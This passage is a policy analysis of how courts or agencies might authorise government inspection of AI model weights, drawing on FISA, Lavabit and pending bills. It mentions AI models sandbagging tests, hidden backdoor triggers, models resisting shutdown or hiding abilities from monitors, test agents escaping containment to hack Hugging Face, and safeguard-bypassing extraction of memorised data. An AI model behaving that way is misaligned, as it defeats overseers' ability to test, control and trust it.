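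Yahoo had to argue without seeing much of the government's case. The government gave the judges a classified appendix that was much longer than the file the two sides shared. The appendix contained the certifications behind the directives and many of the rules for handling what the government collected. Yahoo's lawyers, who had security clearance, asked for a copy of the updated appendix redacted to their clearance level. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2008), the statute did not require the government to provide one, and the court did not order it to.

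The government defended this secrecy in a February 2008 brief, quoted in emptywheel's *The Shell Game the Government Played During Protect America Act Challenge* (2016), by arguing that no court in about thirty years of FISA had found such disclosure necessary to decide whether surveillance was legal. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who asked for disclosure had to explain why they needed documents they had never seen.

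The appendix also contained a January 2008 FISA court ruling on the disputed procedures, but Yahoo's lawyers first read the ruling in August 2014. ZwillGen adds that they could not test the government's assurance that it kept no database of messages incidentally collected from Americans. Even after the hearing, the government answered one of Yahoo's new arguments in a classified filing, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ex Parte Supplemental Brief for Respondent* (2008).

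Yahoo also had very little time. The FISA court ruled on April 25, 2008, but Yahoo's lawyers could not read the decision until April 29, and they could not take notes. They received a copy on May 5, and the government demanded to know that day whether Yahoo would comply. The government then asked for fines of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, which would have exceeded $25 million in the first month. Yahoo began to comply while its appeal was still pending. Its lawyers did not know at the time that the Director of National Intelligence had sworn to the court that a pause "could cause great harm to the United States".

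An AI developer would know more than Yahoo did about some of the government's claims. If officials told a judge that a model could write working cyberattacks, the engineers who built it could answer them. But the developer would know no more than Yahoo did about what officials planned to do with what they obtained, because the rules for handling the weights might well be classified. Those rules matter more for weights than they did for Yahoo's emails, since most of the harm weights can do depends on how their holder uses them.

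### One suspect, 400,000 users

The nearest precedent for a government demand for model weights is a dispute over encryption keys. Lavabit was an email company with more than 400,000 users and a single owner, Ladar Levison. In June 2013 a judge ordered it to help the FBI record the addressing details of one suspect's messages, such as who wrote to whom and when, but not their contents. Lavabit encrypted its traffic with five sets of keys, one for each email protocol it supported, and every customer relied on them. According to the Fourth Circuit's ruling in the case, *In re Under Seal* (2014), anyone who held the private keys could read all the customers' messages in transit and impersonate Lavabit's servers.

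Levison refused to help. After two weeks he offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the 60-day order, or earlier if his schedule allowed. The government turned him down because it wanted the data in real time and could not check what a hostile company chose to give it. A judge ordered him to hand over the keys, and he provided an 11-page printout in tiny, mostly illegible type. The judge then imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day. Two days later Levison provided usable keys and shut the company down.

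In the Lavabit case, the trial judge knew that the company's keys would open every customer's mail, but found it reasonable to expect the government to collect only the suspect's data. EFF, a digital rights group, argued in a brief to the appeals court that a demand exposing 400,000 customers was unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment. As Just Security also observed, the appeals court upheld the penalties against Lavabit without deciding whether the government could compel a company to surrender its keys, because Lavabit had not properly raised its arguments before the trial judge. The ruling is therefore weak authority for compelling a developer to hand over weights.

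The facts are more useful than the ruling. Levison's late offer resembles a developer's offer to run the government's tests on its own machines. The government had good reasons to reject his offer, because email traffic can't be recorded after the fact and the FBI lost six weeks of data while he resisted. In Yahoo's case, too, the review court excused the government from getting warrants partly because delay could make it lose time-sensitive information. A file of weights, however, will normally still be there after a delay. Inspectors can also watch a test while it runs and repeat it if they doubt the result, so they have less need to take the file away.

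Handing over weights is also harder to undo than handing over an encryption key. An email company can replace a surrendered key, and the old one will then decrypt, at most, traffic recorded earlier. A developer can train a new model, but the government's copy of the old one will work as well as before.

### A copy keeps working

When a wiretap order expires, the government keeps its recordings, but they contain only what people said while the tap was running. A copy of the weights can answer new questions for as long as somebody runs it, including questions nobody had thought of when the judge approved the inspection. Officials could run a hundred copies at once, retrain one, or pass one to another agency.

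A judge considering a wiretap asks whose words the government will hear. A judge considering a request for model weights would have to ask what the government will do with the model, and the people at risk might have no connection with the developer. An agency that copied a model for testing could use the same copy to read as many messages in a few hours as SHAMROCK's analysts reviewed in a month.

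The agency could probably rent a model for that work. Having a copy would also free it from the developer's control, the point at issue between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The agency gains more from a copy when the model is unreleased or has no safeguards, because it could not buy access to such a model.

Inspectors could also alter the developer's original weights. A wiretap leaves everyone else's telephone unchanged, but an accidental or deliberate change to the weights a developer is using could affect millions of users. This risk is fairly easy to avoid if inspectors work on a copy inside the developer's building.

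Minimisation is also hard to apply to model weights. Agents who tap an engineer's telephone can delete his calls to the dentist and keep his calls to a foreign spy. But a model's abilities are spread across its weights, so agents who want to test it must keep the whole file.

Existing technical alternatives to deletion are not reliable enough to replace it. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. *Bits and Memories* (2026) reports that it reduced a model's recall of memorised text faster than it reduced the model's general ability. However, larger models retained more of the text, and the paper warns companies not to rely on quantization to remove it. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) replaced a person's real birthday or address with a false one by retraining the model on about ten invented examples. That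 could protect people who ask for it, but somebody would first have to supply each person's true details, and the inspectors would end up with an altered model.

FISA's minimisation rules require deletion and also limit use, and the limits on use carry over better to model weights. A judge could restrict who runs a copied model, on which machines, for which tests and until when. Officials can delete or black out parts of inspectors' notes and transcripts, as they would with intercepted messages. But the limits on the model itself would work only if somebody could check how officials used it. With a wiretap, officials can at least destroy what they had no right to keep and still have the part they need.

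### Probable cause to believe what?

FISA's tests, including the looser one in Section 702, mostly concern who the target is. Whether a model can design a cyberattack does not depend on anyone's nationality or loyalty, and the developer may be honest and may not know the answer either.

Congress could change the test to require probable cause to believe that a model has a dangerous ability. But before a first inspection, officials would often lack the evidence to meet that test because only the inspection could provide it. Suppose that one new model in fifty has a serious ability that ordinary questioning misses. Officials would not have probable cause to inspect any particular model, yet inspecting all fifty would be worthwhile. The general plans that courts accept for administrative searches suit this situation better.

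The rewritten test at first blocks useful inspections, but it becomes too easy to meet as models improve. If every leading model can find serious flaws in software, officials will have probable cause to inspect all of them, and the judge will have no reason to refuse any application. The test will then do little to restrain the government.

Probable cause still makes sense when officials suspect a particular deception. An employee might report that the company trained a model to fail the government's tests, or inspectors might find that the model on sale behaves differently from the one they examined. A judge can weigh such evidence much as in a fraud case, and the evidence would justify a deeper search than a routine inspection allows.

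### Personal text inside the weights

Weights have something in common with communications, because a model can memorise parts of the text it was trained on. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of famous books and asked them to continue. The team recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after bypassing its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% and Grok 3 70.3% without any bypass, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%. Most of the other attempts, on eleven books still in copyright, yielded 10% or less.

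A bestseller is an easy case because copies and quotations of it appear all over the internet, whereas private details usually appear only a few times. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested seven fairly small models on web pages containing email addresses and phone numbers. They gave each model the 200 tokens (words or parts of words) just before each address or number. GPT-J, an older model whose training data included these pages, completed 726 of 4,695 email addresses (about 15%) and 495 of 3,000 phone numbers (about 17%). Qwen2.5 7B, a newer model, completed 328 of the email addresses (about 7%) and 285 of the phone numbers (about 10%).

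An official could seldom use this method to discover anything new, because anyone with the exact 200 tokens probably has the web page too. When Nazare and colleagues reworded the English text, the models recovered only a quarter to a third as many email addresses. Translating it closely reduced recovery less in the newer models. Qwen2.5 7B still produced 227 correct email addresses from Spanish translations that were almost certainly not in its training data.

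Some of these successes may not involve memory. A model given the name Maria Rossi and a company's web address can often guess her email address. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, looked for such hints in prompts in 32 languages. Their largest model completed only about 1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers, and in most of those cases the prompt already contained most of the answer. Sometimes the prompt included a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. When they excluded prompts with strong hints, recovery fell almost to zero.

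*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) makes a related objection to simple tests of memory. Capable models reproduced passages they had never seen about as often as comparable passages from their training data, because they were copying text from the prompt. Researchers therefore have to compare the two rates before concluding that a model remembered anything. This objection doesn't undermine the Harry Potter result, since no model could guess a whole novel from its first sentence, but it makes the figures for email addresses less certain.

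Models can also produce personal details about well-known people in response to direct questions. Ha and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures, including judges and politicians. It produced a precise birthday for all of them, a consistent email address for 58% and a consistent home address for 54%. This means an address could remain available in a copied model after the person had it removed from the internet. The results don't show that an agency could use the model as a reliable directory, because famous people's birthdays are easy to find and a model can repeat a wrong address consistently.

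As with hidden abilities, retraining can bring out personal details that questions alone miss. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught small models to match people with their email addresses, using messages from the energy company Enron. They trained the models on unrelated text until they recalled fewer of the pairs, then retrained each model on its own guesses without supplying any true addresses. This raised recall of 100 test addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison, recall rose from 42% to 63% in a model that had learned the addresses, while a matching model that had never seen them did not improve.

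The method worked much less well when Li and colleagues paired names with random strings, so it probably depends partly on the regular patterns in people's email addresses. Books show the same effect on a larger scale. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), retraining more than quintupled three models' scores for recalling Gillian Flynn's novel *Gone Girl*.

For now, model weights would be a worse source than telephone records or email for an agency that wanted to spy on ordinary people. The privacy risk justifies a rule against searching a model for personal details, but it does not make inspecting a model equivalent to a wiretap. This could change if developers train their models on more private material. Ha and colleagues say that the training data of modern models includes conversations with users. In an experiment reported in *Hubble* (2025), models memorised chat histories that researchers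 had planted in their training data, but they could not infer the personality behind a chat.

### Conversations with the model

The comparison with wiretaps is much closer for a developer's records of its users' conversations. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, divorces and politics. A government that reads those conversations is reading private communications, even if it gained access in order to test software.

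Inspectors will sometimes have a good reason to ask for users' conversations. When researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, officials might reasonably have wanted to know whether anyone else had already used it. They could not have learned this by testing the weights. Searching the conversations might have shown it, but would also have turned up harmless ones from security researchers, students and people who happened to use similar words.

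A judge should therefore treat a request for conversations separately from a request to inspect the model. The rules for wiretaps do fit requests for conversations, because officials can name a person or describe a narrow kind of message, explain why they need the messages, and delete any that turn out to be irrelevant. Officials can also abuse this access, much as FBI staff misused Section 702 data by searching it for campaign donors. Without a separate approval, a safety inspection could become a way to read messages that would otherwise require a warrant.

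Users would not know about the search, so the developer might be the only party able to object. Yahoo could object on its customers' behalf because judges found that Congress had given it that right in the Protect America Act. If a law on model inspections lacked such a provision, a developer might be free to defend its trade secrets but not its users' privacy.

### When to keep the developer in the dark

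Officials sometimes have a good reason not to warn the company about an inspection. The clearest case is a suspected insider, such as an engineer who may be copying weights for a foreign government or may have planted a hidden trigger in a model. News of the inspection could reach the engineer within hours, so a judge could reasonably hear only from the government and approve a secret search of the engineer's accounts.

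Even then, officials seldom need to hide the matter from everyone at the company. They could tell its general counsel or head of security under a nondisclosure order, unless they suspected those people too. They should also keep the plan out of any system the model can read, because a model that recognises a test may underperform on it.

Deceit by the company itself is harder to handle. A developer that expected inspectors might show them a tamer model, delete its test results or retrain the real model before they arrived. Levison's tiny printout is a mild example of appearing to obey an order while making it useless. Officials with evidence of such deceit need to arrive unannounced, which means applying to the judge in secret.

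A wiretap must stay secret for as long as it runs, and the target may never learn of it. The secrecy of a surprise inspection can end when the inspectors arrive, perhaps after a few days. They can record a fingerprint of the weights, secure the test records and prevent anyone from changing either. After that, the developer has little chance to hide the evidence, and a judge can hear its lawyers before anyone retrains the model or takes a copy.

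If a foreign government secretly controls the developer, the company is itself a proper target under FISA and the ordinary reasons for secrecy apply. Officials may also want to keep an inspection secret from the public, for example because news of a dangerous flaw would help criminals before anyone could fix it. That is a reason to close the hearing to the public, but the developer's lawyers can still attend.

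### What stays the same

Some of the FISA court's problems would remain in model inspection cases, even if the developer took part. The government might choose a model to inspect because an informant abroad had reported that somebody had tampered with it. Officials could not safely show the developer that report, and a judge might have to rely on it anyway. The threshold in the NSA's secret benchmark would cause the same difficulty more often. Yahoo's experience suggests that a security clearance does little for a lawyer who has no legal right to see the evidence.

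The government would also appear before the court far more often than any one company. In Yahoo's case, the government knew about an earlier ruling on the same procedures, and Yahoo did not. The Intercept (2014), citing the Washington Post, reported that after the government won, it used the secret decision to press other companies to comply. Those companies could not easily have checked the decision. The review court did not publish an unclassified version of its opinion until January 2009, almost five months after the ruling, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of Oral Argument Transcript from the Protect America Act Litigation*.

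There are few frontier developers, so each might appear in court often enough to build experience, which Yahoo never had the chance to do. But if the rulings stayed secret, each developer would know only its own cases, while the government would know them all. A developer that also wanted government contracts or export permission might hesitate to press a good argument.

The court would also still depend on the government to report its own conduct. While Yahoo's case was pending, the government changed the certifications and procedures behind the directives without properly informing the judge. The FISA court called the changes inexplicable and had to order more written arguments, which delayed the case. Yahoo could not have caught the problem because it had never seen the certifications. The review court still presumed that officials had done their duty, as courts generally do without clear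 evidence to the contrary.

Wiretap targets can almost never give a judge evidence to check against the government's account, but a developer sometimes could. If inspectors work on the developer's machines, the developer can keep its own record of every test and show a judge where it differs from the government's. If inspectors take away a copy of the weights, the judge will have only the government's record.

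## Should a special court, an agency or the ordinary courts authorise inspections?

Whoever authorises an inspection of model weights will have to weigh the government's account against the developer's, often quickly and partly in secret. Congress could give that job to a new court, an agency or the existing federal courts.

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for a court that would approve government access to weights. The closest proposal, published in Lawfare, is for AI companies to build internal courts, but those would decide how a company's models should interpret ambiguous rules, such as those on when to refuse a request. The case for a permanent court or board whose approval the government would need before inspecting weights therefore has to draw on proposals for related institutions and on the FISA court's record.

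### The case for a permanent body

The best reason to have a body that authorises inspections in advance is that later review can come too late. If a judge rules in March that officials should not have copied a model in January, the officials have already had two months to run it. A mistaken refusal usually only delays the inspection. Approval before access therefore matters more for weights than for most things the government inspects.

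A permanent body would also gain experience from hearing many similar cases. A federal trial judge chosen at random might see one dispute over model weights in a career, while a member of this body who handled ten a month would soon know what retraining can reveal, when inspectors want a copy only for convenience, and which officials tend to exaggerate. The body could employ engineers, much as the FISA court employs lawyers, and keep a member on duty for emergencies. It could also store sensitive papers in one secure building instead of sending them to courthouses around the country.

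A body that decided every case could at least treat similar models alike, and developers might welcome that consistency. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, complained in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria".

The administration has itself considered a permanent body. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a board of independent technical experts to review models under federal supervision. He based the idea on FINRA, a body funded by the securities industry that polices brokerage firms under a federal commission. Industry money would pay for expert staff and computing power, which governments struggle to afford. But Hassabis proposed the board to test models, and a body that runs tests is badly placed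 to judge whether those tests go too far.

### The case against it

Overseers are said to be captured when they come to share the outlook of the people they oversee. A court for model inspections could be captured by security officials or by developers, because its judges would hear from the same few officials every week and from the same few developers. The developers could also afford excellent lawyers and might later hire the court's engineers. A body funded by the industry would have another reason to keep the industry happy.

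Specialised courts also make it harder to notice mistakes. When ordinary courts disagree about a law, the disagreement is public and a higher court can settle it. FISA court judges, who mostly followed one another's orders, approved the bulk collection of telephone records for years, but an ordinary appeals court ruled against it when the question got there. A single court for AI inspections could misread its statute in its first case and repeat the mistake for a decade, particularly if it published few of its decisions.

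A court that doesn't really scrutinise requests can be worse than none, because its orders might make abuse easier by reassuring companies that would otherwise resist. In SHAMROCK, the telegraph companies' legal worries pushed the Secretary of Defense to go to Congress, and an order from a secret court would have removed that pressure. A developer with an order can likewise tell its customers that it had no choice.

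Such a court may also have too few standards to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's proposal for federal AI legislation and found that most of what would make it work "has yet to be built", including methods of measurement, definitions of thresholds and organisations able to assess models. Until the thresholds are defined, a judge cannot decide whether a model exceeds them.

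These objections apply most strongly to a court that hears only one side and keeps its reasoning secret. They would be much weaker if the developer took part and could appeal to an ordinary court, but Congress might then not need a separate court.

### What ordinary courts can already do

Judges in patent and trade secret cases routinely let one company's experts examine another company's source code. A typical order keeps the code on a computer with no internet connection, often at the office of the owner's lawyers, and limits how many pages the experts may print. Inspectors could study model weights under a similar order, although they would need far more computing power. Judges can also appoint their own experts. Since 1980, the Classified Information Procedures Act has given judges rules for handling classified information in criminal trials.

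Ordinary courts would be slower and less predictable than a special one, and the government might look for a friendly district to file in. Congress tried a partial remedy for patent cases in 2011, when it began a ten-year pilot programme that let judges in selected districts volunteer to take more of them. A similar programme for inspections, with perhaps a dozen judges and security-cleared engineers to help them, would provide most of the expertise of a special court. Appeals would still go to the regular appeals courts, which publish their rulings by default.

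### Three bills that leave the decision to the executive

The bills before Congress take a different approach. Each puts an executive department in charge and leaves judges to deal with whatever disputes follow.

The most elaborate is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Secretary can start with a provisional order based only on a preliminary finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides in writing that there is no time.

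Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on June 1. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, which an official chosen by the Secretary may run. The Secretary then has 30 days from the request to decide. The provisional order lapses by July 16 at the latest. To continue beyond that, the Secretary needs a final order, which lasts 90 days and requires a written finding. Each renewal requires a new finding by the Secretary.

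No court can lift the provisional order in the meantime, except on a claim that the law is unconstitutional. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, but the judge can set it aside only if it is unlawful or "arbitrary", which usually means the official gave no sensible reason. The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted 18 days, and under this bill restrictions of that length could begin and end without a judge considering the evidence.

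A developer would still be in a better position than Anthropic was. The Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and prove that it was sufficient. Congress would get a copy within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders and explain any redactions. No other official, including the President, could restrict a model mainly because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue if one tried. But an official could get around this rule by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, for example, relied on export control rules about foreign military intelligence.

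Private firms would do most of the inspecting. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, each of the largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed verifier and give it unredacted materials and records at any time. The summary does not specify whether these include weights. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. This arrangement has the considerable advantage of keeping the model away from the intelligence agencies, but the developer would choose its own inspector. To offset this, the bill would require verifiers to be independent of the industry and let the Commerce Department revoke their licences. It would also stop states from passing new laws requiring developers to open their weights to auditors.

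Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply after a "covered incident", such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding an ability from its monitors, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, could then order the developer to take proportionate action, up to turning the model off. The developer would have to preserve the weights, and CISA would check compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

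The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The developer would have 60 days from the order to challenge it in a federal appeals court. Disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill does not require the government to publish its orders.

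It also does not limit what inspectors may copy or keep, even though a forensic review of a model that evaded its monitors could easily involve the weights. The omission may have been an oversight, since the inspection is only meant to confirm a shutdown, but it would still leave an agency with access to a frontier model and no rules for handling it. A developer that refused entry could argue that the Fourth Amendment entitled it to a decision by a neutral party before the inspection, as hotels are under the Supreme Court's *Patel* ruling. The government would answer that a model out of control is an emergency.

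The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models were in a test when they broke out and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the company could argue that the bill would not have covered that attack. The argument should fail, because the bill describes red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left. But a developer could still use the wording to litigate the kind of case the bill is meant for.

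The third bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, goes furthest on access. It would create an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy, which also oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers would have to provide their code, training data and weights on request. A company could not deploy a model without complying and would face steep daily fines for violations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would also have to draft a plan for permanent federal oversight.

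The department is a sensible choice of inspector because its laboratories have supercomputers, classified networks and long experience of guarding dangerous information. But a developer that thought a request excessive would have to withhold its product while it contested the request, which few companies could afford for long. Most would probably hand over the weights, so the courts would rarely decide how much the department was entitled to demand.

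### Europe's inspector has no spies

The European Union already has the power that Congress is debating. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if a company's documents are not enough to show whether it is following the rules, or if the Commission needs to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU market. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The act does not mention weights, but the quoted wording is broad enough to cover them. The Commission must state the purpose of each request and the reasons for it. It does not need a judge's approval beforehand, but a company can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

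These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the act, according to The Next Web (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

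Unlike American inspectors, the Commission runs no spy agency or army, so it has much less use for a model once the test is over. A narrow mandate removes the conflict of interest that arises when the NSA tests a model it would like to use, though it does not make the weights any safer from thieves. The AI Act excludes national security, however, so it would not restrain a European intelligence service that wanted the same weights.

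### Britain's double lock

Britain requires both a minister and a judge to approve its most intrusive surveillance warrants. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the minister first decides that a warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who must have held high judicial office, then reviews that decision before the warrant takes effect. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the chief commissioner to reconsider the decision. In an urgent case the warrant can start at once, but a commissioner must decide within three working days whether to approve it. A commissioner who refuses can order officials to destroy what they collected.

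The commissioner normally hears only the government, as the FISA court does, and usually publishes no opinion. Commissioners also serve three-year terms that the government can renew, which gives them a reason to stay in its favour. The FISA court's single seven-year term is better.

Britain has a clear advantage in oversight after approval, because the commissioners' office also employs inspectors who visit the agencies and check their records. Even so, MI5, the domestic security service, broke the rules on storing and deleting intercepted data for years. It told the chief commissioner in 2019, and a tribunal later ruled that it had been holding data unlawfully since late 2014. Judges had kept approving its warrants because they didn't know about the breaches. These went undetected despite two approvals and a team of inspectors, so a promise to delete model weights would need much closer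 checking than an annual visit.

The British procedure for technical capability notices gives companies more protection than the one for warrants. These notices can require a company to maintain the ability to give the government access to data. The minister must consult the company first, and a judicial commissioner must approve the notice. The company can then ask for a review in which a commissioner considers whether the notice is proportionate and a board of technical experts considers whether it is practical. Both must let the company present evidence. In 2025 Apple challenged a notice that reportedly demanded access to encrypted backups, and a tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the existence of the case secret. An AI developer facing an inspection would similarly need warning, a judge's approval, a review by independent engineers and a chance to respond.

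### A lawyer for the secret evidence

British and Canadian courts use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who argue against the government in closed hearings, mostly in cases where the government wants to deport or restrict someone as a security risk. Unlike the FISA court's amici, they act in the interests of the person excluded from the hearing. Once they have seen the secret evidence, however, they generally cannot talk to that person about the case without permission.

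Britain's highest court limited the use of secret evidence in 2009, when it held that a man under strict security controls had to know enough of the case against him to give his special advocate useful instructions. Canada's Supreme Court had struck down a one-sided procedure for deporting suspected terrorists in 2007, and the Canadian Parliament responded by adding special advocates.

Canada's special advocates can sometimes see more than the papers the government chooses to file. In 2009 the government admitted that it had failed to disclose an informant's lie detector test in the case of Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian accused of links to terrorism. The judge then gave Harkat's special advocates the informant's file. Similar access might have exposed the omissions in the Carter Page applications, although in Harkat's case the government admitted its failure before the advocates received the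 file.

A developer would need a special advocate only for evidence that its own lawyers could not see, such as a foreign informant's report of tampering with a model. Its own lawyers would do a better job with everything else. The ban on the advocate talking to the developer after seeing the secret evidence would do more harm than it does in a deportation case, because the developer's engineers would be the people who could tell whether the report was technically plausible. The advocate would therefore also need help from a security-cleared engineer.

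### The wind farms in Oregon

The best American precedent for a company's right to answer a security decision is a case brought by Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners. In 2012 Ralls bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of officials who review foreign purchases for security risks, told Ralls to stop building. President Obama then ordered it to sell, and neither he nor the committee showed Ralls the evidence.

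The law barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but in *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that it could still review the procedure. Because the President's order took away Ralls's property, the Fifth Amendment entitled the company to notice, the unclassified evidence, and a chance to rebut that evidence. No court decided whether Ralls's turbines were a threat, and the company settled with the government the following year.

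A developer whose weights the government meant to copy would have a good claim to the treatment required by *Ralls*, which is more than Yahoo received in 2008. But *Ralls* covers only unclassified evidence, so a developer could not use it to see the NSA's benchmark. It also does not guarantee a hearing before a judge, since the officials who made the decision can hear the developer's reply themselves.

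The table compares the main schemes. The last three do not concern AI.

| Scheme | Who decides | When a judge comes in | Who is heard | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act emergency orders | Commerce Secretary | After a final order | The developer, in a departmental hearing | Final orders, with redactions |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | After the order | The developer, by petition | Nothing guaranteed |
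| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | If a dispute reaches court | The developer, if it contests a penalty | A plan for later oversight |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | After a decision | The developer, by reply and in court | Judgments, if the developer sues |
| British warrants | Minister and judicial commissioner | Before the warrant, or within three working days | Government only | Yearly reports |
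| Canadian deportation cases | Federal judge | Before deportation | Both sides, plus a special advocate | Open rulings and summaries |
| US foreign investment review | President | Afterwards, mainly on procedure | The company, on unclassified evidence | The President's order |

None of the AI schemes involves a judge before an inspection. The British and Canadian schemes involve a judge earlier, and in the Canadian scheme the judge also hears both sides.

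### Can federal judges decide with only one side present?

An American version of early judicial approval would have to fit Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal judges to deciding "cases" and "controversies", normally real disputes between two sides. A judge may not give the government general legal advice.

Search warrants are a familiar exception to the rule that courts hear both sides, because each warrant belongs to a larger dispute in which the other side can usually respond later. Judges have also long granted uncontested requests, such as applications for citizenship, which the Supreme Court accepted as "cases" in 1926. Courts have relied on comparisons like these to uphold individual FISA orders. They would probably uphold an order to inspect one model for the same reason, especially as they already issue administrative warrants to inspect factories without hearing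 the owner.

Approving a year's worth of rules is harder to defend, because the judge has no particular search to review or person to protect. A federal appeals court nevertheless upheld the FISA court's review of Section 702 in *United States v. Muhtorov* (2021), over one judge's dissent. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. If Congress made judges approve general rules for inspecting AI models, a developer could argue that the judges were helping to write policy instead of deciding a case.

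A second rule affects what happens after a judge refuses to authorise an inspection. In 1792 several federal judges objected to a law that had them decide veterans' pension claims but let the Secretary of War set their decisions aside. Courts have since treated the episode, known as *Hayburn's Case*, as a ban on letting executive officials overturn a court's judgment. Congress could not let the President overrule a judge's refusal, though it could let officials act first in an emergency and seek approval afterwards.

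Including the developer in the hearing would remove most of the constitutional doubt, because the judge would then have an ordinary dispute to decide between a government that wants the weights and a developer that wants to withhold them. One-sided hearings on model inspections may be constitutional, but a law that relied on them would be easier to challenge.

### Can the President fire the overseers?

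A board of experts avoids the limits of Article III because its members are not judges, but the President can probably dismiss them, as recent events at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board illustrate. That independent board, which reviewed the telephone records programme, examines counterterrorism programmes and advises the President and Congress.

In early 2025 the Trump administration removed all three of the board's Democratic members (Hendrix, 2025, *Watching the Watchers*). That left one member, and the board needs three for a quorum (EPIC, 2025). Two of those removed, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued.

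Their case went to Reggie Walton, the former presiding judge of the FISA court. In May 2025 he ruled the dismissals unlawful (Bloomberg Law, *US Privacy Board Democratic Members’ Dismissal Overturned*, 2025). Walton wrote that if the President could remove members at will, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

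The appeals court in Washington suspended his ruling on July 1. It noted in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (D.C. Circuit, 2025) that the board's statute did not limit the removal of members. Courts had occasionally read such a limit into a statute, but only for bodies that decide cases, which this board does not do. In October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on a similar dismissal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

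That ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter* (Supreme Court, 2026), came on June 29, 2026. The Court decided by six votes to three that Congress could not stop the President from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected independent agencies. In the majority's view, the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so anyone who exercises part of it must answer to him. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now fire members of dozens of similar bodies at will.

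A board that authorised inspections would almost certainly fall under the ruling. The Court described carrying out a law "against private parties" as executive power, which would plainly include ordering a developer to open its weights. Deciding disputes in a formal hearing would not exempt the board, because the Court also counted the commission's in-house hearings as executive. A purely advisory board has a better argument for independence, since the Court left that possibility open for bodies that exercise no executive power. Members of an AI board could therefore expect less protection the more power it had to stop an improper inspection.

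The privacy board's appeal was apparently still undecided on November 13, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to preserve the board's independence. Even if the former members win, an AI board with real powers could not count on the same result.

The Court left two possible exceptions. On the same day, it upheld protection from removal for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, citing a distinct historical tradition that no AI board could claim. It also declined to rule on specialised courts outside Article III, such as the Tax Court, whose judges serve fixed terms. Congress could model an AI inspection court on one of these, but the dissenting justices asked what would exempt such courts from the majority's reasoning. The Court might not settle that question until after the President had fired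 a judge in the middle of a dispute.

### What a quorum rule could do

Congress can still restrict how a board acts, even if it cannot protect the members. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a commission can act. On a board with seats for both parties, a high enough voting threshold would require at least one vote from the party opposing the President.

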